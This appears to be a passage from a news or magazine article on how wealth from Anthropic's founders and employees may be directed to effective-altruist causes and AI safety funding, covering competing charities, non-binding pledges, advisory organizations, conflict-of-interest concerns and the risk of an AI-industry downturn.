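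There is some reason to count at least some of Anthropic's co-founders as effective altruists. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, recalls that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students, they spent a car journey discussing how to investigate which charities could do the most good. But the label is a poor guide to how a billionaire will spend money 20 years later. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings program for American children. An EA charity evaluator would be very unlikely to rank that program first.

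Advocates for other causes are already preparing to ask for some of the new wealth. Peter Singer called it a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a nonprofit for wild animal welfare, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy and has spoken to a couple of Anthropic employees. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has built up its supply of mobile phones so that it can reach more people. If these groups attract much of the money, a large increase in EA giving might do relatively little for AI safety.

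The money may also arrive slowly, or not at all. One EA Forum commenter pointed out that none of the founders' pledges is legally binding. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, but says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Employees can put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them an immediate tax deduction and lets them choose charities later. The money could stay there for years unless they set a deadline.

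New donors will need advice, and EA-linked organizations are ready to provide it. Coefficient appointed a managing director for philanthropic advice in October 2026, and Longview already helps wealthy people design their giving. An Anthropic engineer who has never called herself an effective altruist could give her shares to either organization and end up supporting the same groups as Moskovitz. AI safety funding would then come from a wider range of donors but might still be guided by similar judgment.

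AI safety organizations that become independent of EA could also come to depend on the AI industry. Critics on the EA Forum fear that Anthropic's employees will mostly fund technical research that suits the company, and will avoid campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI is unlikely to receive much of their money. Coefficient is trying to limit a similar conflict of interest in its investments. When it buys shares in private AI and biosecurity companies to support their work, it normally donates them to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it won't profit from the AI policies it funds.

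The industry's fortunes affect the older donors as well. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund's founder, Chen, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose around 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported that Claude put the chance at 10 percent, and said their own guess would have been higher. Such a fall would cut the founders' pledges from $112 billion to about $22 billion. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, in which case the field's old and new donors would lose money at the same time. Another respondent thought this might not matter much, since a crash would probably mean that AI was advancing more slowly and safety work was less urgent.

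Coefficient is encouraging its grantees to expand before any of this becomes clear. It argues that organizations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years, and that a larger field will be able to use the new donors' money well. But that money may arrive late. Redwood's grant covers two years and Epoch's three, so both may need more funding, from Coefficient or someone else, before the founders have given away much of their money.
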